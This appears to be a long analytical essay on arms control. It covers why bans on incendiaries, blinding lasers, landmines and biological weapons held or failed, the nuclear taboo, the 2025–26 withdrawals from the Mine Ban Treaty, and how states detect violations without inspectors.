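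The protocol forbids air-delivered incendiary attacks on any military target within a concentration of civilians. An army may use ground-launched incendiaries against a military target if it is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes precautions to protect them. The protocol does not limit incendiary attacks on enemy soldiers in the open or in bunkers. Watts takes this as evidence that states still valued the weapon.

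Another gap in the definition is that it covers only munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. This usually excludes white phosphorus shells, which armies use to make smoke or signal to troops, although the burns they cause are just as severe. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation argued in 2024 that white phosphorus becomes an incendiary weapon when an army uses it in populated areas to burn people. That interpretation depends on the user's purpose, which outsiders may find even harder to establish than the designer's.

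Human Rights Watch, in a briefing that describes the position as of October 2025, found recent uses in several wars:

- In Ukraine, a Russian quadcopter drone dropped improvised incendiaries on vehicles outside a cancer hospital in Kherson in November 2024. Photographs showed that they were ambulances. Two days later a drone dropped another device through the roof of a shop in the region.
- Five more videos from Ukraine, dated between September 2024 and January 2025, appear to show rocket artillery or drones spreading burning material.
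- In South Sudan, the air force dropped barrels of flammable liquid in at least four attacks in March 2025 and killed at least 58 people.
- In Syria, researchers found evidence of incendiaries dropped from the air and launched from the ground in 2023 and 2024, and in Gaza and Lebanon they found evidence of white phosphorus.

Some of these uses may have been legal, since the protocol binds only its parties (117 states at the time) and usually excludes white phosphorus. The attack on the ambulances is much harder to reconcile with the rule. States have also been unable to discuss closing the gaps, because the convention's meetings require consensus and Russia has blocked dedicated talks on incendiaries since 2021.

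Scharre and Lamberth list the protocol's outcome as mixed, but in their history of the convention they call its rules on mines and incendiaries generally "a miserable failure". For incendiaries, "mixed" is more accurate. Human Rights Watch, which wants a complete ban, reports that large-scale air raids with these weapons have not occurred in recent years, and credits both public outrage and the law. But armies with precise bombs also have less reason to burn down a city, so they may have given up little by stopping these raids.

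### Why one protocol held better

Suffering cannot explain the difference, because burns are among the worst injuries in war and napalm was at least as notorious as any laser. The table applies Watts's criteria to the two weapons. He discusses effectiveness, deployment and wounds for both, but some of the other entries are inferences from his account.

| Criterion | What favours a limit, according to Watts | Blinding lasers | Incendiary weapons |
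|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | The weapon offers little that others do not | Favours a limit | Works against it |
| Novelty | No consistent pattern | New | Old |
| Deployment | Armies have not yet adopted the weapon | Favours a limit | Works against it |
| Medical compatibility | Doctors cannot treat the wounds by normal means | Favours a limit: no cure | Partly favours it: burns need intensive care |
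| Disruptiveness | The weapon does not upset the balance of power | Favours a limit | Favours a limit |
| Notoriety | The public finds the weapon repellent | Favours a limit | Favours a limit |

Flame and gas differ most clearly in effectiveness and deployment. Flame can travel around corners and through openings into bunkers and caves, and it spreads beyond the point of impact when it ignites the surroundings. Watts thinks few weapons can match this. Gas can also enter a bunker, but it acts more slowly and may blow back on the attacker.

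Low value is a plausible explanation, but comparing incendiaries with blinding lasers does not isolate it. States already had incendiaries in stock when they accepted Protocol III, whereas none had to withdraw a blinding laser from service. The laser rule also bans the weapon altogether, while Protocol III forbids incendiaries only in some places.

Protocol III poses another problem for the theory, because it too required states to give up little when they signed it. They kept their incendiaries and could go on using them against enemy troops. Compliance became harder later, whenever an enemy took shelter in a town and a commander had the weapon at hand. Commanders never face that choice with a laser that no army has built. Compliance therefore depends on how valuable the forbidden act is to the person who could commit it, and it can be very valuable even if the diplomats thought they were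 giving up little.

### Bullets, weather and the seabed

Expanding bullets are the hardest of the older cases for Royse's view. They flatten inside the body and make a larger wound, and the Hague Declaration of 1899 forbids their use in war. Britain had clearly wanted them, since it produced them at the arsenal near Calcutta that gave them the nickname "dumdum". Royse called them inefficient, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that police forces prefer them today because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander.

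Armies have mostly kept to the ban on expanding bullets. The United States never joined it, but its forces use these bullets only in narrow situations such as hostage rescue. One likely reason is that a soldier without expanding bullets still has a rifle and ordinary ammunition, so the army loses some stopping power but no capability. The ban also built on an 1868 agreement against exploding bullets. States disagree about which modern bullets the ban covers, so its record is less clear than it seems.

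There is less evidence of demand for environmental weapons. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to hamper enemy supply routes, but renounced the practice in 1972 out of concern about what future technology might allow. The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 then banned hostile techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", so it does not cover smaller efforts. Scharre and Lamberth judge the convention successful and think that such weapons would undoubtedly have military value. That value was largely hypothetical, however. States gave up a possible future weapon that nobody knows how to build, so their compliance is weak evidence of restraint.

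The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. The dispute in the negotiations was over other military installations. Moscow wanted to remove them all from the seabed, and Washington refused because it relied on sensors there to track submarines. The final treaty did not ban the sensors. Both powers could already hide nuclear missiles in submarines, which can move, so a fixed launcher on the seabed would have added little. The treaty's success is weak evidence for any method of enforcement, since there is little sign that either side wanted the weapons it gave up.

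### Is the argument circular?

A sceptic can object that scholars often infer a weapon's low value from the fact that states agreed to ban it. Watts comes close to this when he suggests that governments may have concluded that blinding lasers offered too little advantage to justify the suffering. Part of his evidence is that they accepted a complete ban. He also suggests that the bans on chemical and biological weapons may reflect how ineffective those weapons were. If a ban is enough to show that a weapon was useless, no ban could disprove the claim that states give up only useless weapons.

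A weapon's value should be measured with evidence from before the ban, such as what states had spent, built or ordered, and whether a legal substitute could do the same job. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a good substitute narrows the gap between having the forbidden weapon and going without it, so states have less to gain from cheating.

The American military spent hundreds of millions of dollars on blinding lasers and planned to buy thousands, and a Chinese company had one on sale. Yet states lost little by renouncing them, because dazzlers, anti-optical lasers and guns all stayed legal. Expanding bullets were also in real demand and also had an adequate substitute. No state seems to have invested seriously in nuclear launchers on the seabed. Incendiaries had a long record of use and few equivalents against bunkers. The availability of a substitute therefore fits these outcomes better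 than spending does, although five cases cannot establish a general rule.

Both measures have flaws. Spending may reflect a contractor's influence or hopes that the weapon later fails to meet. The Pentagon official's remark that nobody needed blinding lasers came in September 1995, after the policy had changed, so it may be an after-the-fact justification. The available substitutes depend partly on the ban itself, because negotiators write the exceptions to protect whatever their armies value most, as the American delegation did with the laser protocol. A government can make almost any ban easy to accept by drawing it narrowly enough, but the ban then prevents less.

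Low military value does not explain every success, such as the major powers largely keeping their poison gas off the battlefield in the Second World War. A weapon's value can also change after states have signed an agreement. Drones over Kherson gave troops a cheap way to drop incendiaries on a single vehicle or through a hole in a roof, whereas the drafters of Protocol III had mass air raids in mind.

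## Stigma, and what happens when a banned weapon becomes useful again

Stigma is meant to explain why a state holds back even when a weapon would help it and no enemy could retaliate with the same weapon. Leaders may find the weapon so repugnant that they never seriously consider it. Or they may want to use it but fear losing allies or voters, or expect their own officers to object. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, a leader's own repugnance makes all cheating less attractive, while other people's disapproval matters only if they find out.

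Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies at war hold back because they fear enemy reprisals, and doubt that disapproval abroad has much effect. The history of poison gas cannot show which matters more, because the main powers of the Second World War faced both a stigma and enemies who could retaliate. Nuclear weapons and landmines are better tests, because the United States has fought several enemies that had no nuclear weapons, and the campaign against landmines never relied on threats of retaliation.

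### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it explains less well why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or Iraq. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral norm also held the United States back. She finds that American officials barely debated in 1945 whether using the bomb was acceptable. By 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained of a taboo on atomic weapons and agreed that it had to be destroyed. This is strong evidence that the taboo existed, since both men saw it as an obstacle and neither shared it. The United States later accepted defeat in Vietnam without using a nuclear weapon, and its leaders never came close to using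 one in the Gulf War of 1991.

Other explanations fit some of the same facts. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to fighting scattered guerrillas, China or the Soviet Union might have entered the war in Vietnam, and American leaders may have feared, out of self-interest rather than shame, setting a precedent for others. Tannenwald accepts that such calculations mattered but thinks they were not enough. Her claim is hard to check because when a taboo works perfectly, nobody raises the option, so few records exist of anyone rejecting it.

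Surveys can test one of the theory's predictions, that voters would object. In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) showed several hundred Americans a mock news report about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike. Both would kill similar numbers of civilians, and the researchers varied only how likely the conventional strike was to succeed.

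Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) again surveyed several hundred Americans, this time about a scenario with higher stakes. Iran attacks an American warship, and the war that follows stalls. Respondents chose whether the United States should march on Tehran and lose 20,000 more soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force Iran to surrender.

| Nuclear option | Alternative | Approximate share preferring the nuclear option |
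|---|---|---|
| Strike on the laboratory, 90% chance of success | Conventional strike, 90% | 19% |
| The same | Conventional strike, 70% | 39% |
| The same | Conventional strike, 45% | 51% |
| Bomb that kills 100,000 Iranian civilians | Ground invasion | 56% |
| Bomb that kills 2 million Iranian civilians | Ground invasion | 48% |

Most respondents avoided the nuclear strike when it offered no advantage, which suggests some aversion, but that aversion weakened quickly once the nuclear strike worked better. In another version of the Iranian scenario, conventional bombs would kill the 100,000 civilians, and about two thirds of respondents preferred the bombing. The nuclear label therefore reduced support by about eleven points, far less than one would expect of a taboo.

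Later work has partly confirmed these results. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, found that many people in Britain, France and Israel, as well as the United States, would accept nuclear use if it had a clear military advantage. But Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery's *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) repeated the conventional version of the Iranian scenario and found less support for the bombing when people were first asked about the ethics or legality of attacking civilians. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly's study of war games that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972, found the players very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The surveys therefore cast doubt on whether voters would restrain nuclear use, but they provide little evidence about whether leaders, officers or allies would.

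People may also judge foreign armies more strictly than their own. In 2019 researchers asked more than 6,200 people in the United States, Britain and France about an imaginary civil war abroad. Participants read that each side, government and rebel, was either "following" or "violating" the international laws on how combatants may fight. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was about 0.33 to 0.43 for a side that broke the law and 0.52 to 0.58 for one that kept it. The difference was largest in Britain and smallest in France.

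Support for practical help rose less. On a seven-point scale from sanctions to aid, compliance usually moved the average about half a point toward aid. Support for military intervention stayed low, rising in Britain from 12% to 16% when the foreign government obeyed the law. A follow-up with 549 Americans in 2024 found that compliance mattered more when the conflict affected important American interests. In real conflicts, governments and rebels dispute accusations, so foreign publics rarely get a report as clear as the one in the survey. Even so, a combatant who needs foreign money or weapons has more reason to care about stigma than one who doesn't.

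### A mine ban built on states' own reports

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes close, whether that person is a soldier or a child. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, forbids its parties to use, make, store or transfer such mines under any circumstances. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. Each party reports on its own stocks. Parties can ask one another for clarification and vote to send a fact-finding mission, but there are no routine inspections.

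Campaigners do some of the checking. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reviews each state's record every year from public information, though it stresses in *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) that this is not "a formal inspection regime". It counts 94 parties that have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. These figures depend heavily on what governments declare, but a government that wanted to keep its mines could have stayed out of the treaty, as 31 states had done by late 2025. Greece and Ukraine joined but missed their deadlines for destroying their stocks, in 2008 and 2010, and both still hold mines.

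The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also relies mainly on states' own reports. It bans weapons that scatter many small explosives, some of which fail to go off and then endanger civilians much as mines do.

### Effects on states that never joined

States outside the treaty have no legal duty to follow it, so changes in their behaviour are better evidence of stigma than changes in members' behaviour. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, more than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines. Twelve remain on its list of producers, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be active. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States stopped production without joining the treaty.

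Disapproval of antipersonnel mines was partly a cause of the treaty as well as a result of it. The United States suspended exports of the mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty and in the same month that six organisations founded the campaign against them.

The effect on use is harder to judge. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) credits the treaty with making mines shameful, and claims that even the major holdouts largely avoided using them for years. That was never true of Myanmar, whose forces have laid mines every year since the International Campaign to Ban Landmines published its first report in 1999. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, the campaign found new use by the governments of four non-members: Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most of the other 27 were not fighting a war in which mines would have helped, so their restraint is weak evidence of the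 treaty's effect. American restraint is stronger evidence, because the United States fought long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq while using almost no antipersonnel mines, though it also had better substitutes than most armies.

Votes at the United Nations show a similar limit, with the stigma spreading least among the governments that value mines most. Support for the yearly resolution backing the treaty grew from 142 states in 1997 to 173 in 2024. Yet 13 non-members, including India, Israel, South Korea and the United States, abstained year after year, and Russia moved from abstaining to voting against. Several abstainers say they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but have unique security needs.

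Armed groups often seek foreign recognition, so they should be sensitive to stigma. At least 70 have promised since 1997 to stop using mines. But no group made a new promise between January 2024 and October 2025, and armed groups in 13 countries laid mines during the campaign's latest reporting period.

The United States set aside its ban on exporting antipersonnel mines when a partner was in danger. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to transfer the mines, with an exception for the Korean Peninsula. In November and December 2024 it announced two shipments to Ukraine, which belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty and so had no right to accept them. The United States had also begun sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023, but neither country belongs to the convention that bans those weapons.

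### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition convention. On 18 March the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed on 1 April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare.

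The reasons are less convincing because the armed forces had not asked for mines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines found that three of the five had recently said they did not want them.

| State | Earlier military advice | Notified withdrawal | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | December 2024: no current need to leave | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | January 2024: advised against leaving | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
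| Lithuania | None cited | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | June 2022: mines not a critical and necessary capability | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | None cited | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Latvia's commander had argued that more modern weapons could do the same job as mines, that mines do little against armoured units, and that guarding minefields around the clock in peacetime would take many soldiers. Finland completed a new review in March 2025 but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the military assessment had changed or ministers had overruled it. Ministers may also have wanted mines in order to send a signal to Moscow and reassure their own voters.

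All five governments had supported the treaty until shortly before they left. They voted for the UN resolution in favour of it and condemned Russia's use of mines. In October 2024, Finland and its Nordic neighbours urged every state to join. Less than six months later, Finland announced that it would leave. A government can easily support a norm it has no wish to break, so its speeches and votes are weak evidence of how strongly stigma will restrain it once it wants the weapon.

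The reaction was widespread but mild. At least 22 parties, the African Group of states, the UN secretary-general and 101 Nobel laureates expressed concern, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. The president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that the consensus against mines was starting to fracture. The ICRC had already warned in 2024 that reversals on mines and cluster munitions could weaken treaties that had saved countless lives. Yet the International Campaign to Ban Landmines calls other parties' public reaction "relatively muted" and records no penalty beyond criticism. Poland and the Baltic states also acted together, which spread the blame among them.

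A press release for Landmine Monitor (2025) called the treaty "stronger than ever in numbers", with 166 parties, in the month that the first three withdrawals took effect. By late November 2026, five states had left and Lebanon had joined, bringing the total to 162. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), an announcement by a mine-clearance charity, says these were the first withdrawals from the treaty ever to take effect. All five states belong to NATO, and their withdrawal reduced the number of parties among its 32 members from 31 to 26.

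Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Poland and Finland, two of the five, plan to make millions of antipersonnel mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), which summarises the campaign's latest findings, does not include any of the five among the governments it names for new use. Cluster munitions may follow the same course. Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) notes new threats of procurement and proliferation.

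Human Rights Watch, in *Landmines* (2026), links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The withdrawals can explain almost none of these casualties, because the first took effect in the last week of the year. About half of the casualties occurred in Myanmar and Syria.

### Has the stigma failed?

On a pessimistic reading, stigma restrains states only while they do not need the weapon. The five states gave up mines when Russia seemed a manageable neighbour and reclaimed the right to use them when it no longer did. Ukraine, which was fighting for survival, found ways around the ban without leaving the treaty. This reading fits Scharre and Lamberth's view that military value is the most important influence on whether states want arms control.

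A more hopeful reading is that the stigma still holds except where the threat is greatest. The five states that left are about 3% of the treaty's members, and all lie on or near Russia's border. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and criticised the withdrawals. Lebanon joined despite its recent wars, giving up more than the Marshall Islands or Tonga, which joined in 2025. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still urging states to recommit in June 2026. By early December, no other state had left.

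The geography supports the hopeful reading, but the military advice weakens it. If governments left the treaty even though their own commanders had recently seen no need for mines, then a modest expected benefit was enough to outweigh the stigma once Russia had changed the politics. Most of the parties that stayed have not faced a similar choice, so their membership is weak evidence of how they would act under threat. The record suggests that stigma can keep a state from using or making a moderately useful weapon in ordinary times, but does not reliably restrain a government that fears invasion.

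### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

A state that no longer wants to keep a ban can leave it or break it in secret. Leaving damages the state's reputation immediately and with certainty, while breaking the ban in secret does so only if others find out, in which case the state also looks like a liar.

Suppose a state loses one unit of standing if it leaves a treaty and two if it is caught cheating. Secret cheating then damages its reputation less, on average, only if the chance of exposure is below 50%. For a biological weapons programme with a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 0.2 units, compared with one for leaving. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated, while Estonia left the Mine Ban Treaty. An army cannot easily hide factories, training and minefields along a border. It also has less reason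 to hide them, because a minefield deters an invader only if the invader knows about it. States may therefore leave a ban openly when violations are easy to see, but stay in and cheat when violations can be hidden.

Leaving a treaty openly does less damage to trust than secretly breaking it. Other states know which governments have left, and they can still rely on the promises of the rest. The mine treaty also requires six months' notice, which gives neighbours time to prepare and critics time to object. But each departure makes the next one less remarkable, so other states may follow. Similarly, when a company publicly rewrites a safety promise, others in its industry may do the same.

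The treaty's rule on timing may have encouraged the withdrawals. A party cannot leave while it is at war, so a government that expects to want mines in a future war has to leave in peacetime. Finland left while it faced no immediate military threat, which fits this explanation but does not show that the rule influenced its decision.

In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of the war. It argued that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances under which Ukraine joined, but the treaty does not allow suspension. Three months earlier, Ukraine had reported that it did not produce antipersonnel mines, while Ukrainian groups were using social media to raise money for 10,000 mines for drones to drop. The posts suggest that mines were being produced and used in breach of the treaty, though the International Campaign to Ban Landmines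 could not establish the scale. Ukraine said it was investigating possible use by its own forces.

Cambodia's conduct suggests that the stigma still matters to governments that remain in the treaty. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines along their disputed border, where several Thai soldiers had lost limbs. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its own side of the border. It did not defend the use of mines or threaten to leave the treaty.

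## Seeing and tracing violations without inspectors

When Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines in 2025, nobody doubted that there were mines along the border, because soldiers had stepped on them. But Thailand also had to show that Cambodian forces had laid them and that they were new, since the treaty does not forbid a country to have old mines still in the ground. Noticing an event, proving that it broke a rule and tracing it to a culprit are separate tasks, and a state that relies on its own means of detection may manage one and fail at the next.

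All three tasks are usually easier when an army uses a banned weapon in battle. An attack leaves wounded people, contaminated soil and pieces of the weapon, often within reach of an enemy that has strong reasons to publicise them. The time and place of the attack also narrow the list of suspects. Secret development, by contrast, happens on a state's own territory, where the witnesses are employees it can punish for talking. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted only the most observable stage, the use of chemical and biological weapons on the battlefield.

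### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1972 convention covers the stages that are harder to see. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Research on vaccines and protection against disease remains legal, so whether a laboratory may hold anthrax depends on how much it has and why. Britain, which proposed the ban in 1968, did not think verification was technically possible. The United States did not insist on inspectors. It had renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them.

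A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, which may start an investigation. This route is weak because any of the Council's five permanent members, which included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. No party complained to the Council for almost fifty years. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of biological weapons activity and took its case to the Council, which rejected it, according to an article reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

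### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines. By the 1980s the whole programme employed an estimated 60,000 people at several dozen sites. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war, and some tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains.

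In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached the West within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals. Anthrax occurs in livestock in that region, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the answer plausible.

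Meselson could not take a team to the city until 1992. The researchers interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip that began at the laboratory and ran downwind, and animals had died along the same line in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Bad meat would not have caused deaths in that pattern. By then President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that military work caused the outbreak.

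Outsiders noticed the outbreak in less than a year but needed thirteen years to prove that a leak had caused it. That proof did not fully settle whether the convention had been broken, because the convention allows some work with anthrax for defence. The leak was easy to trace to the Soviet army, since no one else could have been running that laboratory.

Western intelligence agencies had suspected a Soviet violation since the 1970s, but they did not know how large it was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied everything. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened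 its main military laboratories.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991. By then the United States had kept its promise for two decades, but it had been unable to convince the Soviets, whose restraint it wanted in return.

Iraq illustrates both kinds of mistake. It concealed most of its biological programme for years after the 1991 Gulf War, even though UN inspectors were in the country. Coe and Vaynman note that the truth emerged only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fell out with the family and defected. Having missed so much, American intelligence agencies then treated a lack of evidence as normal for a government so good at hiding things. In 2002 they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons programmes it had in fact suspended.

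In both countries, defectors revealed what satellites and spies had missed. Defections are a poor basis for deterrence because rivals cannot count on them, even though a government planning to cheat cannot know whether someone will talk. Pasechnik, for example, did not defect until some fifteen years after the Soviet expansion began.

### Three decades of talks about checking

Revelations about the Soviet programme helped persuade states to negotiate a protocol that would add verification to the convention. From 1995 they worked on a draft that included declarations of relevant sites, visits to them and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that the checks would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defence work and commercial secrets. The difficulty of telling a weapons plant from a vaccine plant was one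 obstacle to the talks, and according to Daley, disputes over export controls were another.

The negotiators worked by consensus, which gave every state a veto. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on the convention's meetings, recalls in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that several delegates wanted to continue without the United States, but the consensus rule prevented them.

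States exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. CBW Events (2025) reports that 117 had arrived by December 2025, a record for the sixth year in a row. Only about six in ten parties had submitted one, and nobody checks what they write. The Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 while it was running its weapons programme.

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Progress has been slow. In December 2025 the parties' annual meeting could not agree on its programme of work, according to the report of the BWC Meeting of States Parties. The working group met again in August 2026. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes delegates, including those from the United States, questioning whether any future arrangement could be legally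 binding. It also reports that India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every party. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions.

By the end of that session, delegates had agreed in some form on 93.5% of the draft report, including most of the passage on compliance. That figure overstates the progress, because the passage only lists what a further working group might discuss about verification and does not set up any checks. Delegates also continued to disagree over trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out controls on transfers of biological materials and technology as deeply contested. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026.

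The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice, partly because it would cover investigations of alleged use.

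Guthrie also defends the convention. He gives it much of the credit for biological weapons having spread less widely than many commentators feared half a century ago. He may be right, although a small secret programme might have gone undetected.

### Yellow rain

It can also be hard to establish whether a banned weapon has been used in war. In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with fungal toxins. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance, after which people fell ill and died. The United States reported finding the toxins in leaves and victims' blood, and attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks.

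Meselson and other scientists examined the yellow spots and found mostly pollen, much of it empty, as if digested. They concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which sometimes defecate together in flight. Laboratories in several countries tested other samples for the toxins and mostly found none. A UN team could not enter the areas where the attacks had supposedly happened, and in 1982 it reported that it could neither prove the allegations nor dismiss the circumstantial evidence.

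The bee explanation accounts well for the spots but not for everything the refugees described, and some of them may have been attacked with another substance. Most specialists now doubt the accusation about fungal toxins, but the American government never withdrew it.

Laos lacked several of the conditions that normally make battlefield use visible. The alleged attacks took place in remote hills, witnesses reached foreign investigators weeks or months later, and the suspected agent resembled something that occurs in nature. No agreed body had the right to enter and collect fresh samples. The United States therefore pressed a charge of toxin warfare that it could not prove, while not knowing the size of the real Soviet programme. A government that expects such accusations whatever it does has less reason to comply.

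### Battleships

Between the world wars, the great powers checked compliance with limits on large warships without using inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could each own, and set maximum sizes for ships and guns. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller vessels, and neither treaty gave anyone a right to enter a foreign dockyard.

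Governments thought they could detect secret battleship construction without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open and near a town. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, assured ministers in 1921 that "it would not be long" before it heard of a new one. Coe and Vaynman found that American and French officials agreed. Spies and newspapers could report a new hull early enough for rivals to start building their own ships, so a country would gain little by building in secret.

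Land and air forces were different because a country with conscription could turn trained civilians back into soldiers, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. American officials ruled out limits on military aircraft because they could not tell where civilian industry ended and military industry began. Inspections might have helped, but governments feared what else inspectors would learn.

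Even with ships, spies could count hulls but could not easily determine their tonnage. Italy and Japan built cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit. The Admiralty had expected to miss small excesses and considered them tolerable because it was confident it would notice large ones.

It also said there could be no real doubt about the size of a ship's guns, which was too confident. After the treaties had lapsed, Japan built the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi* behind screens and under tight security. Western intelligence knew that Japan was building large battleships, but American estimates long gave them 16-inch guns instead of the 18-inch guns they carried. Japan broke no treaty by doing this, but it showed that a government willing to take enough trouble could hide an important feature of even a very large ship.

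Good detection also could not keep a party in the agreement. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits on numbers ended two years later. The other powers had time to respond, and detection can provide little more than that.

### Two features of a technology

The two variables Vaynman and Volpe used to explain arms agreements also help predict which weapons outsiders can check. One of them, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian versions. It depends on what the object looks like, whether the two versions go through different stages of development, where and how armies deploy it, and how fast someone could convert one version into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has thick armour and heavy guns. A fermenter is harder to classify because, in Daley's example, it can produce beer,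 vaccines or biological agents.

Integration is how deeply a technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. It is high for technologies with many uses and a low cost per unit. High integration exposes more secrets to inspectors, though it does not make violations harder to spot. States can therefore use inspections to make up for poor distinguishability only when integration is low.

The table places several technologies on both variables, following Vaynman and Volpe's judgements.

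| Technology | Telling military from civilian | Integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, since about 1970 | Easy | Low | Limits checked from satellites, with inspections in later treaties |
| Warships | Easy | High | Limits checked by spying |
| Production of nuclear material | Hard | Low | Ban on new nuclear powers, with inspections |
| Chemical weapons | Hard | Low in armies, high in industry | Ban with inspections designed to protect trade secrets |
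| Biotechnology, since 1953 | Hard | High | Ban without inspections |
| Space technology, since 1970 | Hard | High | Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
| Cyber weapons | Hard | High | No arms control agreement |

The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1962 American analysts could locate Soviet launch sites but could not tell space rockets from nuclear missiles, since both used the same boosters and pads. By 1971 they could, because space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open pads, while the missiles had moved into underground silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change, along with better satellites, made the missile limits of the 1970s possible. Their argument adds usefully to Vaynman's earlier work with Coe, which gives most of the credit to the satellites, but the two developments happened so close together that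 their effects are difficult to separate.

Spacecraft, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. In 1966 American intelligence thought it would be extremely difficult for Moscow to hide bombs in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned them without providing for verification. A decade later both sides had craft that could approach a satellite and either repair or wreck it. During talks in 1978 Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

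The scheme has weak points. Vaynman and Volpe score each variable as either high or low, and they decide the score themselves by weighing the attributes case by case. They also expect no agreement in the category that includes biological weapons, yet they count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for the theory because its verification problems left it flawed. The Soviet programme gives them a good reason for this, but a theory is harder to refute when both a missing treaty and a defective one count in its favour.

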